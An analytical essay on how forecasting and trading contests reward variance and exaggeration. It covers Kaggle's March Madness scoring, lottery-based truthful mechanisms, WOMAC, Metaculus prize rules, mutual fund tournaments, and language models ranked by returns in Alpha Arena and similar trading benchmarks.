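In 2018 Lopez argued that log loss was the wrong rule for a contest with 63 games, a rapidly growing field and large prizes for the top few. He preferred to have entrants predict the points margin of each game and state their uncertainty about it. Declaring an upset would then bring no special advantage. If Virginia is a 20-point favourite, for example, predicting that it will lose by one is as far from the expected margin as predicting that it will win by 41.

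Kaggle instead switched to the Brier score in 2023 but still asked entrants for win probabilities. Suppose an entrant gives an upset a 100% chance when its true chance is 10%. If the upset happens, the entrant's score is better than if they had forecast 10%, by 2.30 under log loss and 0.81 under the Brier score. The scales differ, but each gain is about 4.3 times a good average score per game, using Lopez and Matthews's 0.53 for log loss and, for the Brier score, the 0.187 that Pleuss and Turner's latest model achieved on past men's tournaments. A successful gamble therefore gains as much as before relative to a good score, but the penalty for a failed one is at most 1 instead of unlimited, so gambling is safer.

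The switch from log loss to the Brier score helps entrants who do not gamble. After an upset like UMBC's, an entrant who gave the favourite a 99% chance scores 0.08 worse under the Brier score than one who gave it 95%, a gap of less than half an average game's score. Under log loss, the gap was three average games' worth. Small differences in confidence in heavy favourites no longer decide the top places.

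Kaggle also merged the men's and women's contests in 2023, which doubled the number of games that count. Favourites win more reliably in the women's tournament. In 2022, a gold medal required a log loss of 0.585 or lower in the men's contest and 0.413 or lower in the women's (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026, *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*). Goto has entered since 2019, using a method that turns betting odds into probabilities. He won medals in five of the six contests that included women's games and in none of the three that covered only men's games. If the five medals had fallen at random among the nine contests, the chance of that split would be about 5%. Goto and colleagues suggest that the women's games make the leaderboard less noisy, though the method may instead have a bigger edge over rivals in women's basketball.

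Meanwhile the field grew from 433 entries in 2014 to 3,485 in 2026, which works against the extra games. The argument for Aldous's tournament shows roughly how these balance. Under the Brier score, the error most likely to win is about

σ = z × √(Σ p(1 − p)) / n

where n is the number of games and z is the luck needed to come first, in standard deviations. Scaling up from the 2.5 that fitted a field of 300, z is about 2.6 for 433 entries and 3.3 for 3,485. Using Pleuss and Turner's past scores of 0.187 for men's games and 0.134 for women's to approximate p(1 − p), the error most likely to win falls from 0.14 in a men-only contest with 433 entries to 0.12 in the combined contest with 3,485. Without the growth in the field it would have fallen to 0.09. This assumes that entrants err independently, which overstates the effect, but it suggests that the merged contest still favours forecasts well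 away from the truth.

The number of entries that count may have changed as well. In *My first kaggle competition*, a competitor in the 2025 contest describes submitting two entries and wishing afterward that they had used completely different approaches. Only one entry seems to have counted in 2026, though the evidence is thin because it comes from *Kaggle Competition*, a guide for students at Carnegie Mellon University. With a single entry, nobody can back both finalists, so an entrant who declares a winner of the final has to accept the risk of being wrong.

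### The contests of 2025 and 2026

It is not established whether the winners of 2025 and 2026 overrode their models. Entrants who finished near the top in 2026 describe not doing so. The entry described in *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, which came 92nd and won a silver medal, used plain logistic regression and kept all probabilities between 2% and 98%, so it treated no game as certain. Pleuss and Turner tried pushing their forecasts away from 50% and pulling them towards it, but both changes worsened their scores on past tournaments, so they left the forecasts alone.

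In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026), the 21st-placed entrant argues that any manual adjustment is mathematically guaranteed to make the Brier score worse on average. This is true if the model's probability is correct, but not if the model lacks relevant information, such as a late injury. Even when the model is right, a small adjustment does little harm. Lowering a 93% favourite to 88% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score for that game, or 0.00002 to the average over 126 games.

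Larger bets worsen the expected score more but can still help someone who wants only first place. Giving one team a 100% chance in an evenly matched game adds 0.25 to that game's expected score. Half the time, the entrant gains 0.25 on a rival who said 50%, a lead of 0.002 on the final average, and the other half of the time loses 0.75 to that rival. The proof in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* covers the expected score, but Kaggle awards its prizes by rank.

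## Contest rules designed to reward honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule does not ensure honest forecasts when prizes depend on rank, as Kaggle's contest shows. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who predict a single event and who each want both to score well and to beat the other. According to the summary in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, they found that forecasters who aim for rank typically report probabilities more extreme than their true beliefs. Later researchers have looked for rules that make honest forecasting the best way to win, and most of their proposals pick the winner partly by lottery.

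### Why ranking by score rewards exaggeration

Suppose Ann believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and she expects her only rival, Ben, to forecast 90%. If Ann forecasts 80%, she gets the better score only if the event does not happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she forecasts 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, and her chance rises to 80%. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but winning depends only on which of them scores better.

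Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analyse a contest with two forecasters and one question. One forecaster knows the true probability, say 40%, and the other knows only that it is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed forecaster reports 0% and the other reports 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 55% of the time without ever reporting 40% to the organisers.

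A better ranking method cannot fully solve this problem. A contest is strictly incentive compatible if an honest report gives a higher chance of winning than any other report, whatever the forecaster believes about the outcomes and the rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that no deterministic contest, meaning one in which the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, has this property.

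The proof is a counting argument. With one yes-or-no question and Ben's forecast fixed, there are only four possible results for any report from Ann: it always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. With m questions there are 2^m possible combinations of outcomes, and a report wins in some and loses in the rest, so there are 2^(2^m) possible patterns of wins and losses. That number is finite, but Ann can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. If Ann believes one of them, she has the same chance of winning if she reports the other.

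The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it shows only that some dishonest reports don't lower an entrant's chance of winning. A contest that gave the prize to whoever registered first would be deterministic, and entrants would gain nothing by lying or by being honest.

### A lottery weighted by scores

The same paper proposes to escape the theorem by drawing lots. Its Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, gives forecaster i the prize for a single question with probability

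fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other forecasters)

where n is the number of forecasters and R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their lead over the average rival. The chances always add up to 1, because whatever one forecaster gains the others lose.

Ann and Ben start with equal chances of winning. If Ann reports 80% and the event happens, she scores 0.96 against Ben's 0.99, so her chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.03), or 48.5%. If the event does not happen, she scores 0.36 against his 0.19, and her chance is 58.5%. The table compares reporting 80% with reporting 95%, weighting the two outcomes by Ann's 80% belief that the event will happen.

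| Ann's report | Chance if the highest score wins | Chance under ELF if the event happens | Chance under ELF if it does not | Overall chance under ELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Ann has the best chance of winning when she reports honestly. Her own score, R, is the only part of the formula she controls, so she maximises her chance by maximising her expected score, and a proper score is highest in expectation when she reports her true belief. The incentive is small, however, because a report that differs from her belief by d lowers her chance by only d²/n. Among 100 forecasters, exaggerating by 15 points would lower it by about 0.02 percentage points. ELF therefore removes the reward for exaggeration but penalises it only slightly.

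Subtracting the rivals' scores in the formula matters because a simpler lottery, which makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to their score, would distort reports. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 50% chance and expects the only rival to say 100%. If the event fails to happen, the rival scores 0 and the forecaster is certain to win with any report below 100%. The forecaster's report therefore affects their chance of winning only if the event happens, which gives them a reason to report a higher probability than they believe. Saying 80% instead of 50% raises their overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

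Some earlier lotteries that subtract scores assume that forecasters would not change their minds after seeing their rivals' forecasts. In one such design for four forecasters, the rivals' reports also determine how much a forecaster's own score counts. Rivals tend to give higher probabilities to events that do happen, so the score counts for more when the event happens, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% does best by reporting 84.3%. ELF gives forecasters an incentive to be honest even when they learn from one another.

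ELF often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even someone with perfect foresight has at most a 1 in 150 chance in a field of 300. Asking more questions does not raise this limit if the organisers simply average each forecaster's chances over all the questions. ELF does give better forecasters better chances, and under mild conditions, no other incentive-compatible lottery does so more strongly when there are one question and two forecasters. ELF also needs a score with a lowest possible value, which rules out the log loss that Kaggle used for March Madness until 2022.

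### One lottery for each question

In a second version, I-ELF, the organisers hold a separate ELF lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A more accurate forecaster has better odds in each lottery. These small advantages add up, so the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

Honesty is the best strategy in I-ELF only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, meaning that news about one event would not change their beliefs about another. A single question's lottery affects who wins the prize only when the contest is close. If the questions are linked, the contest may be close more often under one outcome of a question than under the other, and a forecaster could then gain by shading their forecast towards that outcome. In March Madness, a team's easy win in the first round makes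 it look stronger in the second, so the condition would not hold exactly.

The lotteries also add a lot of noise. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez et al., 2021) analyzes how many questions a contest needs to find a nearly optimal forecaster among n. The number grows with log n if everyone is honest and the highest score wins, but with n log n under I-ELF.

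The proof that I-ELF cannot do better uses an extreme field, in which one forecaster is always certain of the right answer and all the others are always certain of the wrong one. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery with probability 2/n, and each rival wins it with probability just under 1/n. With 100 forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect forecaster wins two lotteries on average and each rival about one. But in more than 80% of contests at least one of the 99 rivals wins four or more, while the perfect forecaster does so in only 14%. The highest-score rule would identify the perfect forecaster after one question.

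### Accepting small distortions

Frongillo and colleagues give up exact honesty and in return need far fewer questions. In their main example the chance of winning is

chance of forecaster i = exp(η × Tᵢ) / Σ exp(η × Tⱼ)

where T is a forecaster's total score, the sum runs over all forecasters and η is a small positive number that the organisers choose. If η is zero, everyone has the same chance, and if it is very large the top scorer almost certainly wins. This rule, called multiplicative weights, belongs to a family of machine-learning algorithms called "follow the regularised leader". They favour the leader but include a penalty (the regulariser) for putting too much weight on any one candidate.

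The highest-score rule encourages exaggeration because a tiny change in a report can decide who wins. Suppose three forecasters say 50%, 90% and 10% about an event whose true probability is 50%. The first forecast is the best but cannot win, because one of the other two is always closer to the outcome. Multiplicative weights smooths out such jumps. A forecaster's score on one question changes T by at most 1, and if η is small, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with T over that range. Maximising the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximising the expected score.

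A rule is "nearly" truthful, or γ-approximately truthful, if a forecaster considering a report more than γ away from their belief on any question always has another report that would give them a better chance of winning, whatever their rivals did. Multiplicative weights meets this definition with γ = 4η, as long as η is below 1/4. The more common, weaker definition requires only that forecasters gain little by lying. A contest could satisfy it by drawing lots among all the entrants most of the time, which would not limit how far reports could stray from beliefs.

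Frongillo and colleagues assume that forecasters treat the questions as independent and would not revise their beliefs after seeing their rivals' reports. ELF does not need the second assumption.

Their formulas give a number of questions that is always enough. The table applies them to a contest whose organisers want a 95% chance that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. The larger field is the size of Kaggle's 2026 March Madness contest.

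| Rule | Questions that suffice for 100 forecasters | Questions that suffice for 3,485 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 2,230 |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 237,000 |
| I-ELF | 444,000 | 21.8 million |

The number of questions required under multiplicative weights grows no faster with the size of the field than under the highest-score rule, but it starts about a hundred times higher. These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer questions. But the target of 0.1 is loose. In Aldous's simulated tournament, the least accurate of the 300 contestants had a mean squared error of 0.09, so any winner would have met it. A target of 0.01 would exclude anyone whose typical error is above 0.1 if a perfect forecaster takes part, but it would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

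Few forecasting tournaments ask more than a few hundred questions, and with so few the rule picks a winner almost at random. Guaranteeing the target of 0.1 requires η to be 0.0025, which keeps every report within one percentage point of the forecaster's belief. Over 100 questions, someone with a perfect score on every question would then be only 1.28 times as likely to win as someone who scored zero on all of them. The rule suits machine-learning contests better, because their test sets can contain many thousands of items.

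Organisers can get a similar guarantee by adding random noise to every total and giving the prize to the highest result. The noise gives forecasters less reason to gamble. Frongillo and colleagues leave open whether an exactly truthful rule could work with as few questions. They also point out that forecasters might waste effort looking for the small gains that remain, and suggest an even smaller η to discourage this, though it would require still more questions.

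### Leaders who moderate their forecasts

Monroe and colleagues show that, under the highest-score rule, the best forecaster may have a reason to be dishonest however many questions there are. Organisers who keep the rule often assume that exaggeration stops helping if there are enough questions, but here the incentive is to understate confidence. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing, so they say 50% each time. The informed forecaster does better by moving each forecast halfway towards 50%.

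Suppose a contest has 32 questions, and on each the likelier outcome has a 60% chance. A forecaster who honestly says 60% beats the rivals if at most 14 favourites lose. Saying 55% instead makes the expected score on each question slightly worse, by 0.05², or 0.0025. But each losing favourite now hurts the score less, so the forecaster wins if up to 15 lose, and the chance of winning rises from 73% to 84%.

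Under the Brier score, the winner is the entrant whose forecasts lie closest to the outcomes when both lists are treated as points in space. Monroe and colleagues use this geometry to prove that, given enough questions and honest rivals, the halfway report wins in every case where the honest one would have won outright, and in some others. Adding questions reduces the gain from the best distortion but not its size. With 320 questions in the example, an honest entrant wins about 96% of the time and a hedging one more than 99%. Hedging therefore does little harm to the choice of winner, and may even help it, but it harms organisers who want to use the forecasts, because the most knowledgeable entrant reports 55% when the true probability is 60%.

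A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues compare the two forecasters to sports teams, which slow the game down when they are ahead and try long shots when they are behind.

Between these cases is a range in which honest reporting is roughly the best strategy. Monroe and colleagues prove this for two forecasters who are unsure of each other's reports and each have between about a 20% and an 80% chance of winning. In that range the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score, as it does under multiplicative weights, but without a lottery. The distortion this result allows shrinks as the number of questions grows. But more questions also make a fixed difference in skill more decisive, so eventually the weaker forecaster has almost no chance and the result no longer applies.

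A contest with hundreds of entrants is harder to analyse. Even a very good forecaster is usually behind, because they must beat the best score among all the others. Monroe and colleagues therefore conjecture that good forecasters will exaggerate in large fields. This fits den Rooijen's simulations, in which the most accurate contestants of Aldous's tournament gained by exaggerating, and Landgraf's winning strategy at Kaggle. Monroe and colleagues recommend showing less of the leaderboard, since forecasters who do not know whether they are ahead or behind have less reason to change their variance.

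### Scoring forecasters against the best of their peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used either ELF or the regularised rule, and they think an important reason is that both use a lottery. Their own rule, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), is deterministic and replaces the outcomes with a less noisy answer key.

Suppose an event had a 5% chance and happened anyway. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who said 6% gets a penalty of 0.88, while a worse one who said 30% gets only 0.49. If the best forecasters said 4% on average, WOMAC scores both forecasts against that 4% instead of the outcome. The penalties are then 0.0004 and 0.068, so the better forecaster gets the smaller penalty.

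WOMAC builds a separate answer key for every forecaster and question. To score Ann on question 7, it sets aside all of Ann's forecasts and question 7, then finds the weighting of the remaining forecasters that would have come closest to the actual outcomes of the remaining questions. It applies these weights to the other forecasters' answers to question 7 to get Ann's key for that question. Her score is the sum of squared differences between her forecasts and her keys, and the lowest score wins. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a simpler version in practice, because most contests have more forecasters than questions and the weights would be unreliable. They rank a forecaster's peers by their ordinary scores and use the plain average of the top few percent's forecasts as the key.

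They tested the simpler version on two sets of real forecasts. One came from the 2023 prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten, where 1,683 people had answered all 50 questions. The other came from a forecasting competition run by IARPA, with 58 questions and 304 active participants. They drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, 150 times for each number, and checked how well scores on those questions predicted ordinary Brier scores on 10 others. WOMAC scores predicted the later results better than Brier scores did in both sets, though the gain was smaller in the IARPA data. The advantage shrinks with more questions because the luck in the ordinary scores averages out. An average of about the top 5% of peers came closest to the outcomes, but other cutoffs worked almost as well, and so did using only 100 forecasters.

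This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently across the whole field. But the correlations cover every forecaster, while a contest rewards only the top, and the test does not show how often WOMAC picks the best one.

The method is also most likely to go wrong among the very top forecasters. Suppose events have a 90% chance, and the best peers all say 70% because they rely on the same incomplete news. Scored against those peers, a forecaster with better information who says 90% loses 0.04 on each question, while someone who says 70% loses nothing. The ordinary Brier score would favour the better forecaster by 0.04 on average. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the key is safe from weak forecasters because the outcomes determine whose opinions count, but that does not help if the strongest forecasters share a mistake.

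The case for honesty under WOMAC also rests on an idealised contest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if organisers could score forecasts against the true probabilities, honesty would be the best response to honest rivals. This holds, for example, for forecasters whose errors are normally distributed around the truth and who have no strong prior expectations. They also prove that a less noisy answer key makes the best forecaster more likely to win. They do not prove that honesty is the best response under WOMAC itself, where the key depends on other people's reports. Since WOMAC is deterministic and its questions have yes-or-no outcomes, the counting argument above shows that it cannot be strictly incentive compatible.

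### How Metaculus shares its prizes

Forecasting platforms have instead moved away from winner-take-all prizes. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments with cash prizes, ranks entrants by their Peer scores. A Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score on a question and everybody else's. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each entrant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and entrants with a negative total get nothing.

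Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with five forecasters, 30 questions and a prize pool of $1,000. The best forecaster scores 40 on every question, for a total of 1,200. A second, equally good, joins halfway through and gets 600, and a third scores 10 on every question and gets 300. The other two finish below zero and win nothing. Prizes are proportional to the squares of the totals, so the first three get about $762, $190 and $48. Metaculus has since stopped paying prizes below $50, so today the third forecaster's $48 would go to the other two winners.

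Squaring still rewards variance to some extent, because the average of a squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance. Suppose a forecaster averages 10 points per question with a standard deviation of 30. After 30 questions, the square of the average total is 90,000 and the variance is 27,000, which raises the expected prize by roughly 30%. After 300 questions, the variance adds only about 3%, so the forecaster has little to gain from gambling. This is consistent with Metaculus's statement that the rule is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. The Metaculus Cup, a $5,000 contest held three times a year, has about four new questions a week for four months, or roughly 70 in total. For the same forecaster, the variance would add about 13%.

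The earlier rule was much steeper. Until March 2024, each forecaster's share of the money was proportional to the exponential of their total score, multiplied by the fraction of the time they had a forecast in place. Without that last factor, this is the multiplicative-weights formula with η fixed at 1, applied to shares of the money instead of chances of winning. The totals were sums of log scores, which can differ by several points between good forecasters, and a three-point lead made a forecaster's share about 20 times as large as that of a rival with equal coverage. Metaculus expected the top forecaster to take more than 90% of the money far less often under the new rule. According to Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring*, it also considered prizes proportional to total scores, and wanted to balance rewarding the best forecasters with encouraging people to take part.

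Sempere, in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, describes the same trade-off for lotteries in which better scores earn more tickets. If rewards rise too little with score, entrants have little reason to work on their forecasts, but if rewards rise too steeply, entrants again have reason to gamble on finishing first.

In the 2026 contest that Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus, only forecasts in place on 17 January count towards the $10,000 prize pool, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. Entrants can still gamble when they submit, but they cannot take new risks later in the year to catch up, or hedge to protect a lead.

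### Other ways to game a forecasting platform

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) lists several incentive problems that arise even when forecasters want only a good score and don't care about finishing first.

Ranking forecasters by their average score rewards them for skipping some questions. A forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, because even an exact forecast has an expected score worse than 0.16. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen the average whatever happened. Platforms that score forecasters relative to the crowd have a similar problem. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen, saying 0% gains only a few thousandths of a point. Good forecasters have average leads over the crowd of 0.05 or more, so answering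 would lower their average. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes the problem, and Metaculus now does this with Peer scores.

Ranking entrants by total score also gives them a reason to copy the crowd. The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, so someone who knows nothing about a question can gain by repeating the crowd's forecast. Either Lawsen, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, or Sempere judged that doing this on every question could bring a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts also make the crowd slower to respond to news, because the copiers rarely update. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions.

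Contests that compare forecasters also discourage them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, come without any explanation. Some people may even spread false information. In 2017 an obscure firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. One political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll published it partly to move the market. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider false information an urgent problem for forecasting contests, but thought it could become one if the contests grew.

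A forecaster can also open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts, which makes the real account look better by comparison.

Sempere and Lawsen's most serious finding is a proof that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, and on other sites that used the same software, was not proper even for a forecaster who ignored rank. In some situations, someone with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed. The company behind Good Judgment Open recruits new superforecasters from the site's top 2%, so ambitious forecasters there had a second reason to distort their forecasts.

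## Fund managers and language models ranked by trading returns

Traders can increase the variance of their returns by putting all their money into one asset or by borrowing to hold more of it, whereas forecasters who want more variance have to state probabilities they don't believe. With $10,000 and a leverage of five, a trader holds $50,000 of an asset, so a 1% change in its price changes the value of the account by 5%. Economists have studied the yearly contest among mutual funds since the 1990s. In autumn 2025, language models began competing in a much shorter trading contest.

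### Do trailing funds take more risk?

Investors tend to put new money into the funds that did best over the calendar year, and a fund's fees grow with its size. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that rising from the middle of the rankings to the top brings in more money than falling to the bottom loses. Suppose the top funds grow by 30%, the middle ones stay the same size and the bottom ones shrink by 5%. A manager who gives up a certain middle place for an equal chance of finishing at the top or the bottom grows the fund by 12.5% on average. Managers who are behind at mid-year have the strongest incentive to gamble this way, for the same reason that trailing forecasters exaggerate.

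In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991, comparing each fund's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) late in the year with its volatility earlier in the year. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were winning.

The weak point is the measurement of volatility. An estimate from five monthly returns has a standard error of about 35% of the estimate, compared with about 7% for one from the roughly 105 daily returns in the same months. When Busse (2001) used daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, the pattern disappeared. He traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of each day's return to resemble the previous day's. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.1, gains and losses cancel less often, and monthly returns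 are about 9% more volatile than they would be if the days were uncorrelated. Monthly data can therefore show a difference in risk between two funds with the same daily risk.

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a second bias, a case of regression to the mean. Sorting funds by their first-half returns also sorts them by their first-half risk. In a rising market, for example, many of the mid-year leaders are unusually volatile funds. Their volatility tends to fall in the second half and the trailing funds' volatility tends to rise, even if no manager changes anything. In a falling market, the riskiest funds are at the bottom and the bias is reversed. Schwarz argues that this bias is why earlier studies disagreed. After correcting for it, he found that trailing managers raise their funds' risk in the second half.

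The evidence with the most thorough corrections supports Brown and colleagues, but either of two errors could create or hide the pattern. Even a measurement free of both errors does not prove that managers are gambling, because a fund also becomes more volatile when the shares it already holds become more volatile.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In October 2025 the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade without human help in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. The models traded six cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet with borrowed money on a price rising or falling. Every two or three minutes each model received current prices, technical indicators and its account status, but no news, and chose to trade or hold. The models' only goal was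 to maximise profit. The season lasted 17 days and capped leverage at 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest.

The organiser, Nof1, widened the spread of results. In trial runs, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 asked for fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage. These changes reduced the fees but gave each decision a far larger effect on returns.

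One published trade shows how much leverage can change returns. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought about $67,000 worth of Bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. Sixteen hours later it held three coins worth $91,000 in total, 7.4 times the account's value by then. Over those sixteen hours, Bitcoin rose 2.6%, and Claude's return since the start of the season rose from 2.6% to 23%. Two weeks later, Claude had lost at least 31% of its starting money.

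The table gives final returns from two sources. The first column uses balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted and ForkLog reported in *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final return, founder's figures | Final return, Sina's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −46% | −57% |
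| Grok 4 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | −59% | −63% |

The sources agree on the first three places and the last. Qwen, the winner, had consistently taken the largest positions in Nof1's trial runs, often several times the size of those taken by GPT-5 and Gemini. It made 43 trades during the season, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each. Nobody had told the models to aim for first place, so the difference in variance came from their trading habits rather than a strategy for winning.

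### The order in the second season

In Nof1's Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares. Each model started with $10,000 in each of four parallel contests: a baseline, one with strict limits on losses, one that encouraged high leverage, and one that showed the models their rivals' balances and ranks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

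The ranking did not persist. The news site Aigazine listed average balances for five models soon after the season. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, first and second in the first season, were the bottom two, with about $5,950 each. GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had finished last, came second with $8,912. A new model, Grok 4.20, came first with $11,139.

Grok 4.20's best return was 34.59%, in the contest where models could see their rivals' standings. Its average over all four contests was 12.11%, which means it averaged only 4.6% in the other three. The 34.59% was the highest of 32 results, so it is a poor guide to what Grok would earn next time. Grok made 158 trades in that contest and Qwen made 1,418, but Sina points out that nobody can tell whether Grok traded so little because it saw the rankings. The design could have tested for the behaviour Brown and colleagues looked for in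 fund managers, but eight models trading for two weeks produce too little data.

Asset types, prompts and some of the models changed between the seasons, so the new order could reflect different skills. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing 21 models in two markets, American shares and the betting site Polymarket. A model's risk-adjusted return in one market was almost uncorrelated with its return in the other. Nof1 has planned a longer second season with more controls, which had not started by late November 2026.

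### What two weeks of trading can show

The usual measure of trading skill is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a trader's average yearly return, minus the return on a safe asset, by the volatility of the yearly return. A good fund has a ratio of 1 or 2. Over T years of trading, the standard error of the average yearly return is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing by the volatility again gives

standard error of the Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√T

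Two weeks are 0.038 years, so the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 5.1. For the 17-day first season, it is about 4.6. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) resampled the daily returns of 26 trading runs of about a year each. The typical 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1, as the formula predicts.

Suppose six models with no skill trade independently for 17 days. The best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 5.9 on average, three times that of a very good fund. A model whose true ratio is 2 would beat one whose true ratio is 0 only 62% of the time over 17 days, and 92% of the time over a full year.

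Ranking by return makes this worse, because leverage can then determine who comes first. A skilled, cautious trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 and a yearly volatility of 20% earns about 1.9% on average over 17 days. Suppose this trader competes against five rivals who have no skill but run a yearly volatility of 300%, roughly what an account gets from holding seven times its value in a coin with a yearly volatility of 40%. Each rival has only about a 36% chance of beating the skilled trader, because large percentage losses are hard to recover from. But if the rivals trade independently, the skilled trader comes first about 11% of the time, less than the 17% expected from a random draw.

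Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested whether luck could explain the results of Alpha Arena. On 27 October, in the middle of the first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. Ross simulated a strategy that traded the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency, and about 10% of the runs did as well as the best model. He notes that this falls short of the usual standard for significance. Even so, the comparison favors the models, because it treats the leader as the only entrant. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is about 47%. A week later both leaders had lost most of their gains.

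The same effect shows up across contests. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 arenas in which AI models trade. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two.

### What risk-adjusted ranking fixes

Ranking by Sharpe ratio removes the advantage of leverage. Doubling a position doubles both the average return above the cost of borrowing and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. Nof1 showed each model its current Sharpe ratio to discourage recklessness, though the goal was still profit. Ranking by Sharpe ratio doesn't remove the noise from a short contest, because the standard errors above are for the Sharpe ratio itself.

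Ranking by Sharpe ratio also lets entrants hide risk. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 98% of weeks and loses 49% in the rest, like selling insurance against a crash. Its average return is zero. But 96% of two-week contests include no crash, and in those the strategy shows steady gains with almost no volatility, so its Sharpe ratio is very high. Entrants therefore have a reason to choose strategies with rare, severe losses instead of large swings.

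Third, a high ratio may come from the market. Anyone who held the whole market during a good year has a respectable Sharpe ratio without having picked any investments. Analysts therefore estimate how much of a trader's return came from exposure to the market and to common styles, such as holding recent winners, and call the remainder alpha. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for Alpha Arena, and Sina notes that the first season lacked even a comparison with holding Bitcoin.

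Two studies have ranked language models by their returns in simulated share trading. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade shares in large Chinese companies, using prices from January 2024 to April 2026. The table shows the five models with the highest returns and the one with the lowest.

| Model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Alpha from choosing stocks |
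|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85% | 1.13 | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61% | 0.98 | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61% | 1.15 | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +59% | 0.98 | +0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56% | 0.89 | −7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24% | −0.34 | −77.8% |

The top five all beat the market index, which returned 37%, but only Claude had a positive alpha, and it was barely above zero. GPT-5.5 was second by return, level with Claude by Sharpe ratio and sixth by alpha. The Sharpe ratios of the top five lie within 0.26 of one another, while the standard error over a period of this length is about 0.66, so these ratios are weak evidence of which of the five is better. The evidence that Kimi did badly is much stronger. The four models with the worst alpha also traded far more than the others.

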